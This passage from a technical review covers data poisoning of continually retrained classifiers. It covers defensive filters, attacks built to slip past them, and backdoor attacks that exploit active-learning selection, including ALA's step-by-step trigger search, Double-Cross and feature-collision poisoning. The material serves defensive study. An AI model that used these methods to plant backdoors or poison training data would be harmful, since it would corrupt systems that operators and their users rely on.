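where $\lambda$ is the length of the target weight vector. If each sample removes 10% of the distance, 22 samples reduce it to a tenth and 44 to a hundredth. Lowering $R$ slows the attack, because $C$ grows roughly in proportion to $1/(\eta R)$ when $R$ is small, but it also makes the filter reject more clean data. The attacker adds these samples at the end of the stream, so no later clean data can pull the model back.

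The centroid and slab rules can block such an attack completely, because they tie a sample's position to its label. Let $u$ be the direction from the starting weights to the target. Under the centroid rule, no number of samples can bring the model to the target if

$$u^\top \mu_+ \le -\tau \quad\text{and}\quad u^\top \mu_- \ge \tau$$

In that case, every permitted sample either pushes the weights away from the target or leaves them as far from it as they started. But if $\tau$ exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer class centre, the fast attack works again.

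In the example, an attacker who wants to reverse the classifier has to push its first weight down. The centroid rule prevents this only if its limit is 2 or less, while the slab rule prevents it with any limit up to 8. Suppose clean samples follow a bell curve around their class centre, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each direction. The centroid rule at 2 would keep 59% of them and the slab rule at 8 would keep 82%, so the slab rule gives the same protection while discarding less than half as many clean samples. However, only the norm cap limits samples in the second direction under the slab rule. An attacker could use samples such as $(0,5)$, labelled positive, to raise the second weight and make the classifier depend on an irrelevant feature.

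Some filters permit samples in the attacker's direction but none near the origin, and these can slow an attack greatly. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the attacker wants to raise a model's single weight from 0.5 to 1. One sample is enough if the attacker can choose it freely. If the filter permits only the value 10, the attacker needs at least 8 samples, and if it permits only 20, at least 551. Large values have little effect because logistic regression already classifies them with great confidence, and such samples barely change the weight.

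All these results concern the final model. Wang and colleagues constructed two problems in which the attacker instead wants errors throughout the stream. In the first, inputs have a single feature, and the attacker can cause no more errors on clean samples than the number of poisoned samples they insert. In the second, inputs have 10,000 features, each clean sample uses just one of them, and the attacker inserts one poisoned sample after every ten clean ones. Over a million clean samples, the model has a more than 99% chance of getting at least half wrong. This happens because each clean sample teaches the model about one feature, while each poisoned sample can undo what it has learned about a thousand. A norm cap that admits the clean samples also admits the poisoned ones, because their norms are no larger.

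### Tests with a clean starting set

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on four two-class problems: diagnosing breast cancer from nine measurements, sorting film reviews into positive and negative, telling small images of handwritten 1s from 7s, and telling small images of bags from sandals. In the main test of the attacker who wants errors throughout, 10% of the stream was poisoned.

The slab rule was usually the strongest, the norm rule was weak overall, and the centroid rule fell between them. The slab rule still kept errors low when the attacker's share rose to 20%. The error rate under the centroid rule typically stayed below the share of poisoned samples. The breast cancer data were the hardest to poison and the film reviews the easiest, which fits the theory, since the cancer data have few features and well-separated classes.

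Moderate limits worked best, because a strict filter discards so much clean data that the model learns little, while a loose one lets poisoned data through. If a moderate limit let through 80% of the shop's clean images, for example, it would discard the other 19,900 each month. Discarding that many makes sense when one sample in ten is poisoned, but probably not when only one in two hundred is.

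The operator in these tests had an important advantage, because Wang and colleagues calculated the class centres from a separate trusted set. These sets were large, with 100 samples for a stream of 400 in the cancer problem, 5,000 for 10,000 reviews, and 1,000 for 8,000 images in each of the other two. When Wang and colleagues added one poisoned sample to the trusted set for every five clean ones, the centroid rule failed completely on the reviews and both image problems. With the slab rule, they could still find a limit that gave high accuracy on every dataset.

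More recent evidence suggests that even slight contamination of the trusted set can make filters used with neural networks fail. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five defences that rely on such a set, all of which collapsed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 made it worse than picking images at random. If the shop drew 1,000 images at random from an old month's intake as its trusted set, about five would be poisoned, so it would have to obtain the set another way, such as by photographing the products itself.

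### Poison built to pass several filters

An operator with no trusted set has to fit the filter to the same mixture of clean and poisoned data that it is supposed to clean. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks for this situation. They tested them against the centroid and slab rules and three other filters:

- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the samples it fits worst.
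- The nearest-neighbour filter discards samples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.
- The singular-value filter finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and discards samples that stick out from them.

Koh and colleagues tested each filter separately against poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. With every filter, the classifier's error still rose from 3% to 24% on a set of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

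An attacker can evade the three filters in the list by placing the poisoned samples close together. Each sample then has near neighbours, the model tends to fit the whole group, and the group helps to determine which directions count as normal. Koh and colleagues proved that this clustering does not weaken the attack against common two-class linear models. If some set of permitted samples can produce a given model, the same number of samples at only two distinct positions, one per class, can produce it too. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

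Clustering poisoned samples does not get them past the centroid and slab rules, because 3% poison hardly moves the class centres. The attacker instead searches for the most damaging samples within the rules' limits. This attack had little effect on the handwritten digits 1 and 7, where the classes are far apart and the permitted region leaves little room for harmful samples.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the training procedure and the test set, and the models were linear. A person might have spotted some of the poison, since the emails were represented as word counts, which need not correspond to readable text. But the results show that poisoned samples chosen together can each look normal. A filter's success against random errors or older attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

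Filtering works even less well when the filter is fitted to one update at a time, because an attacker can supply a large share of a small batch. Koh and colleagues added poison equal to 30% of the clean digits. This raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when they planned the attack around the original class centres, and by 7.5 points when they accounted for how the poison moved those centres. They note that an earlier, more specialised attack raised the error by 39 points at the same level of poisoning.

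### Judging a sample by its effect, or by other periods

A filter can also test what a sample does to the model. Under a rule called Reject On Negative Impact, the defender trains one model on a base set $S$ and another on $S$ plus the candidate, then compares their accuracy on a trusted set. The defender rejects the candidate if

$$\mathrm{acc}(S) - \mathrm{acc}\big(S \cup \{(x,y)\}\big) > \delta$$

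where $\delta$ is the largest loss of accuracy the defender will accept. The sample's appearance plays no part in the decision.

Testing whether training on a new message lowers accuracy on a trusted set of emails should help against one attack on the email filter SpamBayes but not another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends spam containing a huge number of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter associates the words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. Training on one such message should noticeably lower accuracy on the trusted set because it affects so many words. In a focused attack, the attacker uses only words likely to appear in one particular legitimate message that they want blocked. The trusted set probably contains nothing similar, so the test would show little change.

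A gradual attack creates a similar problem. In the accumulative attack by Pang and colleagues, whole batches of poison barely affected accuracy until the trigger arrived, so testing one image at a time would reveal even less. The rule also needs labels and is slow. If each test took one second, checking the shop's 100,000 monthly images one at a time would take almost 28 hours. Testing images in groups would be quicker, but one bad image could lead the operator to discard a whole group of good ones.

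A different approach uses the fact that many attacks are short. In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, applied it to network intrusion detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something differs. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues therefore divided 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. Every model then voted on each packet (a small unit of network data) in a further 100 hours of traffic:

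$$\mathrm{score}(P) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_i(P)$$

Each packet $P$ receives the score $\frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i L_i(P)$, where $L_i(P)$ is 1 if model $i$ considers the packet abnormal and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the weight of that model's vote, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The system removes packets whose score exceeds a threshold $V$ and trains the final detector on the rest. If votes count equally and $V$ is 0.45, the system removes an attack as long as fewer than 55% of the models' training slices contain it.

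One detector trained on the raw data caught none of the attacks in traffic from three servers. After this cleaning, it caught all of them, and its false alarms stayed below 0.4% of packets. A second detector caught between 0% and 64% of attacks before the cleaning and between 61% and 87% after it.

The method fails when an attack never stops. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack into every slice and into the data for the final detector, the detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that organisations share models of the abnormal traffic they have seen, since an attacker would struggle to poison every site for the same length of time.

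Voting also delays learning about anything new. If the shop kept one model for each of the last 12 months and used a threshold of 0.45, a new style of shoe would have to appear in seven of those months before the filter accepted it. Cretu and colleagues deliberately removed rare traffic, even when it was harmless, because they wanted a compact picture of normal behaviour. That suits an intrusion detector, but the shop's classifier needs to learn the new style.

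### Filters tested in 2025 and 2026

Filters have had mixed results in recent tests on incoming data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) studies a malware detector that a company retrains on a feed of new files. The attacker alters malicious programs without changing what they do, so that the company's automatic labelling marks them as harmless. The filter consists of three models trained on separate data, which examine a file's byte statistics, its text and libraries, and its structure. The company accepts a file only if all three models agree on it.

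The filter stopped 95.6% of heavily altered files, and the model that examined structure caught 94.2% by itself. The filter kept 84.5% of legitimate data. At that rate, the shop would lose about 15,400 clean images a month.

Without the filter, however, a subtler attack did more harm than the heavily altered files. The heavily altered files made up 6.7% of the training data and reduced the share of malware the detector caught from 94.7% to 93.1%. The subtler attack, which added only a few entries to the list of outside functions a program uses, made up 2.9% of the data but reduced the share of malware caught to 86.0%. Dolejš and colleagues say the structural model easily detects this kind of change, but they give a detection rate only for the heavily altered files.

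The fall to 86.0% also overstates the damage. The poisoned detector had a higher alarm threshold, and its false alarm rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The probability that it scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one stayed at about 0.992. An operator who noticed the shift could recover much of the loss by lowering the threshold. The experiment tested only one round of poisoning, not repeated attacks on later updates.

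Filters did much worse on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack on language models trained on examples from the public. The paper tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations caught no poison, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.378. The poisoned examples were well written, harmless in content and relevant to the topic, so the filters had nothing unusual to detect. *SAGE* notes that filters in general tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison.

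### Keeping a filter up to date

A filter set on clean data gradually goes out of date as genuine data change. In the earlier example, suppose typical positive samples move from $(2,0)$ to $(2,5)$. They are now 5 units from the old centre, so a centroid filter with a limit of 4.5 rejects them. The slab filter still accepts them, but it would reject genuine samples that moved along the other axis to $(5,0)$, where their score is 12. The operator therefore has to update the filter, and if the new settings come from the incoming stream, an attacker can influence them.

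*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this refresh problem in a system that looked for attacks on a large computer network. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most, and raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from those directions. An attacker planning to flood one route through the network could first add junk traffic along it, so that the retrained detector would treat large swings there as normal.

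Huang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *Antidote*, report that this attack raised the chance of evading detection from 3.7% to 28%. The attacker could see only the traffic at their own entry point and added about 10% to the traffic on the affected links for one week.

Huang and colleagues also describe a slower version, called the boiling frog attack. Each week, the operator uses the previous week's detector to remove suspicious traffic, then trains a new detector on what remains. The attacker starts with a little junk traffic and adds slightly more each week, staying close to what the current detector accepts. Most of the junk passes the filter and enters the training data, so the next detector tolerates a little more. They tested weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5% and 15%, the detector began to miss many more attacks within a few weeks. The slower rates took many weeks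 but were harder to notice.

*Antidote* also proposes a defence, which fits the detector using robust statistics so that a minority of extreme readings has less influence. Whether such a defence is enough depends partly on how much of the data the attacker supplies. Suppose an operator resets a centroid filter each month to the average of the samples it has just accepted. The attacker supplies a fraction $p$ of these and places them all at the limit $\tau$, on the same side. If $d_t$ is the distance between the filter's centre and the true centre, then

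$$d_{t+1} = p\,(d_t + \tau), \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad d = \frac{p\,\tau}{1-p}$$

With a limit of 4.5, an attacker who supplies 10% of the accepted samples can move the centre by 0.5, and one who supplies half can move it by 4.5. In practice the result would be worse, because the displaced filter would start to reject clean samples, increasing the attacker's share. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives formal bounds for a detector of this type that updates itself continuously. An unrestricted attacker can poison it effectively, but suitable restrictions can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. The conditions the paper analyses include a limit on the attacker's share of the traffic. An operator could impose a similar limit by capping how many samples from one contributor may influence the filter.

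Some detectors are harder to mislead than others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reported that a type of neural network used to monitor industrial plants was robust to poisoning even though it learned online. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked malware classifiers together with the drift detectors that warn when malware has changed. They found that attacks designed for the classifier worked differently on the drift detector, so testing one does not show that the other is safe.

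The operator also has to decide when to refresh the filter. Drift alarms are an unreliable guide, because an attacker can imitate drift, as Korycki and Krawczyk showed, and the operator cannot tell from an alarm what caused it. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports that in tests on data from networks of connected devices, few drift alarms coincided with poisoning, and there was no clear overlap when the attacker flipped labels. An operator who froze the filter at every alarm would therefore often freeze it during genuine change, when it most needs updating. Refreshing the filter from newly collected trusted data avoids this problem, but someone has to gather and check those data each time.

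### Which clean samples does the filter reject?

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a filter that caught 90% of the shop's poison rejected more clean images than poisoned ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would catch the same 450 poisoned images but flag 4,975 clean ones, so about one flagged image in twelve would be poisoned. The operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.45%, with the same detection rate, for half of the flagged images to be poisoned.

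The filter is still useful. Only 50 poisoned images remain among 94,575, so a random selection of 10,000 for labelling would contain about five instead of 50. If annotators checked all 5,425 flagged images, however, they would use more than half of the month's labelling budget.

Cretu and colleagues had a cheaper arrangement for network traffic. They proposed sending suspicious packets to a second, heavily monitored server that could tell whether a packet really contained an attack. Harmless packets then suffered only a delay. If this server takes $O$ times as long as the ordinary one and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the average processing time rises by a factor of

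$$(1-f) + f\,O$$

With the slower of the two monitoring tools, $O$ was 44. The average time rose by only 4.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but it would more than triple at the shop's rate of 5%.

Some systems correct suspicious samples instead of removing them. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) proposes using a language model to detect and repair wrong labels in data from wearable sensors. This keeps the data but adds the risk that the system will give a clean sample a wrong label.

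The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which clean samples the filter flags. All the distance-based rules treat unfamiliar samples as suspicious, so the flagged images are likely to include many new products, rare products and unusual photographs. Suppose 2,000 of the clean images show a new product line, and the filter flags 60% of them and about 3.9% of the other 97,500. The overall false-alarm rate would be 5%, and the filter would appear to be working as planned, but the shop would lose 1,200 of its 2,000 examples of the new line.

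The operator would not see this loss in the accuracy on familiar products, so they would have to compare the classifier with and without the filter on new and rare classes separately. A looser limit for new products would keep more of their images, but an attacker could then disguise poison as a new product. Discarding novel images also conflicts with active learning, since many acquisition functions would choose those images for labelling.

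## Does choosing which samples to label keep poison out or draw it in?

If the shop chose images at random for labelling, the poisoned share would stay at about 0.5%. An acquisition function that prefers uncertain images can greatly raise that share, because an attacker can produce images the model is unsure about.

Entropy, margin and least confidence often agree on which image to label, but not always. In this example, a model assigns probabilities to four classes:

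| Image | Probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The entropy and least-confidence rules choose image A, where the model's probabilities are spread across the classes. The margin rule chooses image B, where the top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. All three scores depend only on these probabilities, so an image of a new product can score the same as one that someone has altered with noise to make the model uncertain. An attacker who can compute the scores can try many alterations and keep the one that scores best.

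### An attack that raises the uncertainty score

Zhi and colleagues automated this search in an attack called ALA, which plants a backdoor in a model that is already trained and in use. It is a clean-label attack by someone who has the model's current weights, and it has three steps:

1. Rank the incoming images by entropy and label them by hand from the top, until there are enough from the class that the backdoor should produce.
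2. Make 100 variants of each chosen image by adding noise, blurring it or changing its brightness or contrast, then add the trigger to every variant.
3. Keep the variant with the highest entropy, remove the trigger, and use the result to make the next set of variants. Repeat up to 15 times, and submit the best triggered version.

Annotators label these images with their true class, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. Zhi and colleagues tried two triggers, and the more effective one was a faint wave pattern over the whole image.

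The experiments with ALA used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Poison made up 0.5% or 1% of the incoming images. The learner could label 10% of the incoming images, in ten rounds of 1%, and trained after each round. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with the wave pattern and 0.5% poison. Attack success is the percentage of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

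| Selection rule | Poison selected, without the search (%) | Poison selected, after 15 repeats (%) | Attack success after 15 repeats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 8.6 | 16.4 |
| Entropy | 29.1 | 89.4 | 43.7 |
| Margin | 14.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Least confidence | 28.5 | 95.8 | 48.2 |

At these rates, the shop's 10,000 labelled images would include about 447 poisoned ones under entropy selection and 43 under random selection. The attack's success rate was about 10% in other runs where the trigger had no effect, so the backdoor under random selection was weak. Accuracy on clean images was about the same with and without the poison.

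Nearly all the selected poison entered in the first round. The CIFAR-10 pool contained 10,000 images, so the learner labelled 100 in that round, and about 45 of them were poisoned. After the model was trained on those 100, the remaining poisoned images were rarely uncertain enough for the learner to choose.

The lower figure for margin selection does not show that margin is a safer rule, because the attack maximised entropy whichever rule the learner used. An image with high entropy can still have a sizeable margin, as image A does. An attacker who knew that the system used margins could minimise the margin instead.

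Random selection also did not always stop the backdoor. On the house-number images with 1% poison, it selected only 11.0% of the poisoned images, but the attack still had an 84.4% success rate. Entropy sampling selected 86.2% of them, and the success rate rose only to 94.0%. When a trigger is this easy to learn, the operator needs to remove nearly all the poison to stop the attack.

The tests may have made it harder for the attacker to get poison selected, because Zhi and colleagues filled the pool only with images that the model misclassified. The shop's classifier already works well, so most clean images in its pool would probably have low uncertainty scores, and fewer of them would be selected ahead of the poison.

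The attack works well only when the attacker has the weights of the model that selects the samples. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poison on a different model, the poison's selection rate and the attack's success rate fell to about the level of random selection. This happened even when the two models differed only in their random starting weights, because images that were hard for one model to classify were not reliably hard for the other.

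### Attacks that do not need the weights

Keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect it, because some attackers can learn what they need by querying the model. Double-Cross, an attack published in 2021, targets both the acquisition function and the human labeller. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, notes that the attack may need as many as 520,000 queries. The attacker uses them to train a generator, a second neural network that produces the trigger.

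The generator's training penalises triggers that are too visible and triggered images that have a large margin. If the victim's system returns only a label and not its probabilities, the attacker treats a wrong label as a sign of uncertainty. Once the generator is trained, the attacker adds the trigger to harmless images and submits them. In a system that screens advertisements, for example, annotators would correctly mark these images as acceptable. After the system's next update, the attacker could add a stronger version of the trigger to a banned advertisement to get it through.

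On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the model gave the attacker's label to over 90% of images containing the trigger. The poison made up less than 0.1% of the training images, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. On CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, the average success rates were 68% and 48% when the attacker could see only the model's labels. Repeated updates helped the attacker, since 256 poisoned images in each of two updates worked better than 512 in one.

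The researchers also tested the attack on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that selects images and sends them to paid workers for labelling. They used their own model as the victim. The service's default rule selected any image with a margin below 0.5, and every triggered image fell below that threshold. They then mixed 210 triggered images with 790 clean ones and had three workers label each image. The triggered images received the attacker's intended label 98.1% of the time, and the clean images received the correct label 99.1% of the time. Nobody had warned the workers about tampering, so the test does not measure how trained inspectors would perform.

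The attack can take up to 520,000 queries, more than five times the shop's monthly intake, so the operator could slow or expose it by limiting queries per user. Attackers can save queries by stopping the generator's training early, but the trigger then tends to be easier to see.

Another attack requires neither the model's weights nor any queries, because many companies build on the same public components. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network that someone else trained on a large dataset and uses it as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers. The developer then trains only a small classifier on those numbers. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows the public extractor $f$ but not the classifier or the acquisition function. For each image $x_i$, the attacker looks for a small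 alteration $\delta_i$ that solves

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \|f(x_i+\delta)-\mu\| + \beta\,\|\delta\|$$

The first term pushes the image's features towards a fixed point $\mu$, which Müller and Böttinger set to all zeros. The second term keeps the change small enough for annotators to miss, and $\beta$ balances the two. The attacker repeats this for images of every class, so the classifier computes nearly the same features for a bird, a horse and a lorry, even though people can still tell them apart.

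This means the poison will score highly under an uncertainty rule almost permanently. If ten classes are equally common at the same point, the classifier can do no better there than give each a probability of 10%. That prediction has the highest possible entropy for ten classes, and more labels from the same mixture will not reduce it.

Müller and Böttinger started each learner with 20 clean samples and let it request labels for 500 more, chosen by entropy. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, poison made up 12.6% of the pool, but all 500 requests went to poisoned images. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 34.7%. On CIFAR-10, poison made up only 1.3% of the pool, but every request again went to a poisoned image, and accuracy fell from 43.2% to 26.7%. Part of this damage came from the wasted labels, because the only clean images the model trained on were the first 20.

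A two-layer classifier resisted somewhat better than a one-layer classifier. On STL-10, it selected 86% of the poison, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 70.0%. Retraining the extractor together with the classifier stopped the attack completely, but this takes far more computation, and many more labels than a new system has. Preparing the attack took little computation, at about two minutes per image on a laptop processor, or 16 hours for all 500.

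### What honest labelling can prevent

Annotators are a defence in their own right, since attackers who cannot choose labels have fewer ways to influence the model. In their 2019 study, Wang and colleagues analysed this "labelling oracle" defence. The attacker chooses an input $x$ of limited length, and a labelling rule $g$ supplies its label, so the permitted samples are

$$\mathcal{F} = \{(x,y) : \|x\|\le R,\; y=g(x)\}$$

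The model is again logistic regression, in which each sample moves the weights in the direction $yx$. Fixing the label of every input therefore limits the directions in which an attacker can push. Let $u$ be the direction from the current weights to the attacker's target. There are three possible cases. The theorem covers the first two, and Wang and colleagues illustrate the third with separate examples:

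- If the permitted samples allow every push in direction $u$ up to some size, the attack is fast, as it is under the norm filter.
- If all the permitted pushes lie in a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and no point in that region lies in direction $u$, no number of samples can reach the target.
- If the permitted samples allow some pushes in direction $u$ but no very small ones, the attack may be fast, slow or impossible.

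For example, suppose an input is positive when its first feature is above zero and negative below, and annotators always label it correctly. The model starts with weights $(1,0)$. Every sample raises the first weight, because its first feature and its label have the same sign and so their product is positive. An attacker therefore cannot reverse the classifier with any number of honestly labelled samples.

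But the attacker can still make the classifier depend on the irrelevant second feature. To move the weights to $(1.1, 5)$, they need to push in the direction $(0.1, 5)$. The input $(0.1, 5)$ is truly positive, as is any shorter input in the same direction, so the fast attack works. The new model gives the input $(1,-1)$ a score of $1.1-5=-3.9$ and classifies it as negative, although it is positive.

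Clean-label backdoors work in a similar way. If every sample is labelled correctly, an attacker can't teach the model that a kettle is a toaster, but they can still add a faint pattern to every toaster image they submit. But the theorem doesn't cover backdoors in neural networks. Wang and colleagues also left the oracle out of their experiments because they had no suitable labelling functions for the real datasets.

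If the labellers themselves may be dishonest, the operator can ask several people to label the same image. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, calculate the chance that at least one of $h$ independent labellers is right as

$$P_h = 1-(1-P_1)^h$$

where $P_1$ is the accuracy of one labeller. An earlier study put human accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 93.91%, and three people then give a probability of about 99.98%. But having one correct answer among three does not tell the operator which it is. Lin and colleagues discard an image unless all three labels agree. If errors are independent, three labellers with this accuracy are all correct only 83% of the time, so the rule would discard about one clean image in six. A majority vote would be right about 99% of the time and would discard far fewer.

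Labelling all 10,000 of the shop's images three times would also triple the cost. Lin and colleagues reduce this cost by relabelling the latest batch only if the updated model's accuracy falls by more than a set amount. They test each updated model on a secured set of labelled data that attackers don't know about. If the three new labels agree with each other but not with the original, the system lowers its trust in the original labeller.

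They combined these checks with a selection rule based on diversity instead of uncertainty. The rule clusters the unlabelled images, then chooses the images in each cluster that are farthest from any labelled image. The system also alters copies of labelled images to create extra training data without further labelling.

The test used eleven labellers and 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs. Honest labellers made mistakes 5% of the time, and a malicious one labelled every aeroplane as a frog. With random selection and none of the checks, accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, even after the model had trained on all 3,000 images. The full method reached 89% with about a third of the images.

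This comparison is often the best evidence available that active learning can help against an attacker, but it does not isolate the effect of the selection rule. The random learner also lacked relabelling, trust scores and the secured test set, which seem better suited than the selection rule to catching a dishonest labeller. The random learner's failure is also surprisingly large. If the labellers shared the work equally, the malicious one would have mislabelled only about 9% of the aeroplanes, which should not normally reduce a two-class model to guessing.

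The selection rule did save labels. With no attack, the full method needed an average of 572 labels to reach 89% accuracy, while random selection needed 1,186. Lin and colleagues also tested 67 poisoned images designed to cause errors on particular targets. The method again reached about the same accuracy as random selection with half the labels. These results suggest that diverse selection did not draw in enough poisoned images to do harm, but they do not suggest that it kept them out. Overall accuracy is also a poor test of a targeted attack, because such an attack is meant to leave it unchanged.

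The labelling checks protect much less against ALA or Double-Cross, where the original label is correct. Three honest people would agree on that label, and a backdoor would not lower accuracy on the secured set enough to trigger the relabelling.

### Selection rules that are harder to exploit

An operator could instead make it harder for the attacker to predict which samples the system will choose. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested a mixed rule in which the learner chooses the sample with the highest expected utility with probability $p$, and otherwise chooses the most uncertain one. To estimate a sample's utility, the learner tries each possible label, retrains, and measures how confident the new model is about the data as a whole.

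The attacker in this test knew the training data and the current decision boundary, the line where a two-class model's uncertainty is greatest. In each round, the attacker added one sample on that line, chosen for its low expected utility, but did not falsify any labels. Miller and colleagues used a simple linear classifier on artificial data with two features and on handwritten 5s and 6s.

Pure uncertainty selection was the best rule without an attack but the worst under attack, when it always chose the attacker's digits. The attack only delayed learning on the artificial data, though the delay was much longer on the digits. Pure expected utility resisted the attack but settled on a less accurate classifier. On the artificial data, this was because it chose too many samples from one class. The mixed rules did well with and without an attack. Accuracy under attack improved as $p$ rose from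 0.25 to 0.75, but the choice of $p$ made little difference otherwise.

These experiments were small, using 2017-era linear models and pools of about 200 samples. The selection rule would also be hard to scale, because with ten classes and 100,000 images, the shop would need a million trial retrainings to choose its first image. Some of the attacker's digits looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. Miller and colleagues point out that real annotators can reject samples they cannot classify, which would stop such an attack without changing the selection rule.

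A simpler mixture of uncertainty-based and random selection might not help a system that selects images in large batches. In ALA's CIFAR-10 test, 89.4% of the poison ranked within the top 1% of the pool. At that rate, if the shop chose 5,000 images by entropy and 5,000 at random, the entropy half alone would include about 447 poisoned images. Mixing worked for Miller and colleagues because their learner chose one sample at a time, so each random choice could pass over the attacker's latest sample.

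For a large batch, the operator would have to add randomness among the top-ranked images themselves. One way is to draw the $n$ images for labelling at random from the $m$ most uncertain. If all $P$ poisoned images are among those $m$, the expected number selected is

$$P \times \frac{n}{m}$$

With 500 poisoned images and 10,000 labels, drawing at random from the top 50,000 would admit about 100 poisoned images. Drawing from the whole pool, which is ordinary random selection, would admit 50. A wider draw makes the labels less informative, however, because it includes more images that the model already handles well.

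Zhi and colleagues propose randomising the acquisition function or combining several, but they did not test either. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a 2019 review of defences, adds that a system may have good reasons to use more than one acquisition function anyway. Uncertain samples help refine the boundary between known classes, for instance, while outlying ones may reveal a class that nobody has labelled yet.

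An operator could also select images with a separate model that it never releases or lets anyone query, though this too is untested. ALA's failure to transfer between models suggests that poison made for the public classifier would gain little advantage. A separate model would probably not stop the attack by Müller and Böttinger if it used the same public feature extractor as the classifier.

Diversity rules could help there. The colliding images are almost no distance apart, so once the learner has labelled one, a rule like that of Lin and colleagues should avoid the others. An attacker could respond by spreading the poison over many distant points, and Zhi and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt their method to such rules. Mendez describes a rule that uses both a sample's entropy and the density of the data around it, and reports that it improved robustness by up to 24.4% over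 existing methods. This rule may be weak against poison that arrives in tight clusters, because the clusters create dense regions of their own.

Theory also limits how much labelling effort a secure learner can save. Chen et al. (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, designed an algorithm that handles corrupted labels without assuming anything about the corruption beforehand. If there are $C$ corruptions among $n$ unlabelled samples, the algorithm needs roughly $C$ extra labels and reaches an error of about $\varepsilon + C/n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. Both figures omit constant factors, and the label count also omits logarithmic ones. With 500 corruptions in 100,000 samples, the added error would be on the order of half a percentage point.

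*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) studies a stricter requirement, in which the learner must guarantee individual predictions against an attacker who targets them. For the strongest version of this guarantee, active learning can save many labels only if the corrupted share of the pool is small.

### Filtering before or after selection

The shop could run a filter on all 100,000 incoming images or only on the 10,000 that the acquisition function selects. If the filter catches 90% of the poison in either place, and entropy selects 89.4% of any poison in the pool, about 45 poisoned images remain in both cases. The order mainly affects the cost and how many clean images the shop loses.

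Filtering after selection means inspecting a tenth as many images, so the operator can use a slower, more careful test. Poison is also easier to find because selection has concentrated it, from 0.5% of incoming images to about 4.5% of those selected. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, roughly four in five flagged images would be poisoned, compared with fewer than one in three if the filter ran at intake.

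However, that false-alarm rate is probably too optimistic, because the acquisition function also selects the strangest clean images, and a filter that looks for unusual samples would flag many of them. If the filter wrongly flagged 10% of the selected clean images, only about 30% of the flagged images would be poisoned, and the advantage over filtering at intake would disappear. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using clean images that the acquisition function selected, not a random sample of clean data.

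The filter can also run between selection and labelling. The operator then doesn't pay to label the rejected images and can replace them with the next ones in the ranking, though the replacements must be inspected too. A filter that runs after labelling can use the labels, which helps with rules such as the slab filter. But at a 10% false-alarm rate, the shop would discard about 955 clean images it had already paid to label.

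A late check also covers tampering after selection, for example at an outside labelling company. Mendez compared poisoning before and after selection and found that the backdoor consistently had a higher success rate when the poisoning came after. At that stage, attackers can alter images they know the model will train on. Mendez notes that few attackers have this access, but an intake filter would miss any tampering by those who do.

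Checking the selected images as a group can also expose a surge in one class, which a test of each image alone would miss. In the first round of ALA's CIFAR-10 test, about 45 of the 100 images were poisoned, and all 45 came from the attacker's chosen class. With ten equally common classes, the operator would expect about ten from each. A new product line could cause a similar surge, so the operator should look for other evidence before rejecting the batch, such as whether the images came from one contributor. Limiting the number of selected images per contributor would reduce the risk without the operator having to decide which images are bad. If no contributor could supply more than 100 of the 10,000, an attacker with one account could get at most 100 poisoned images labelled, however uncertain the model was about the rest.

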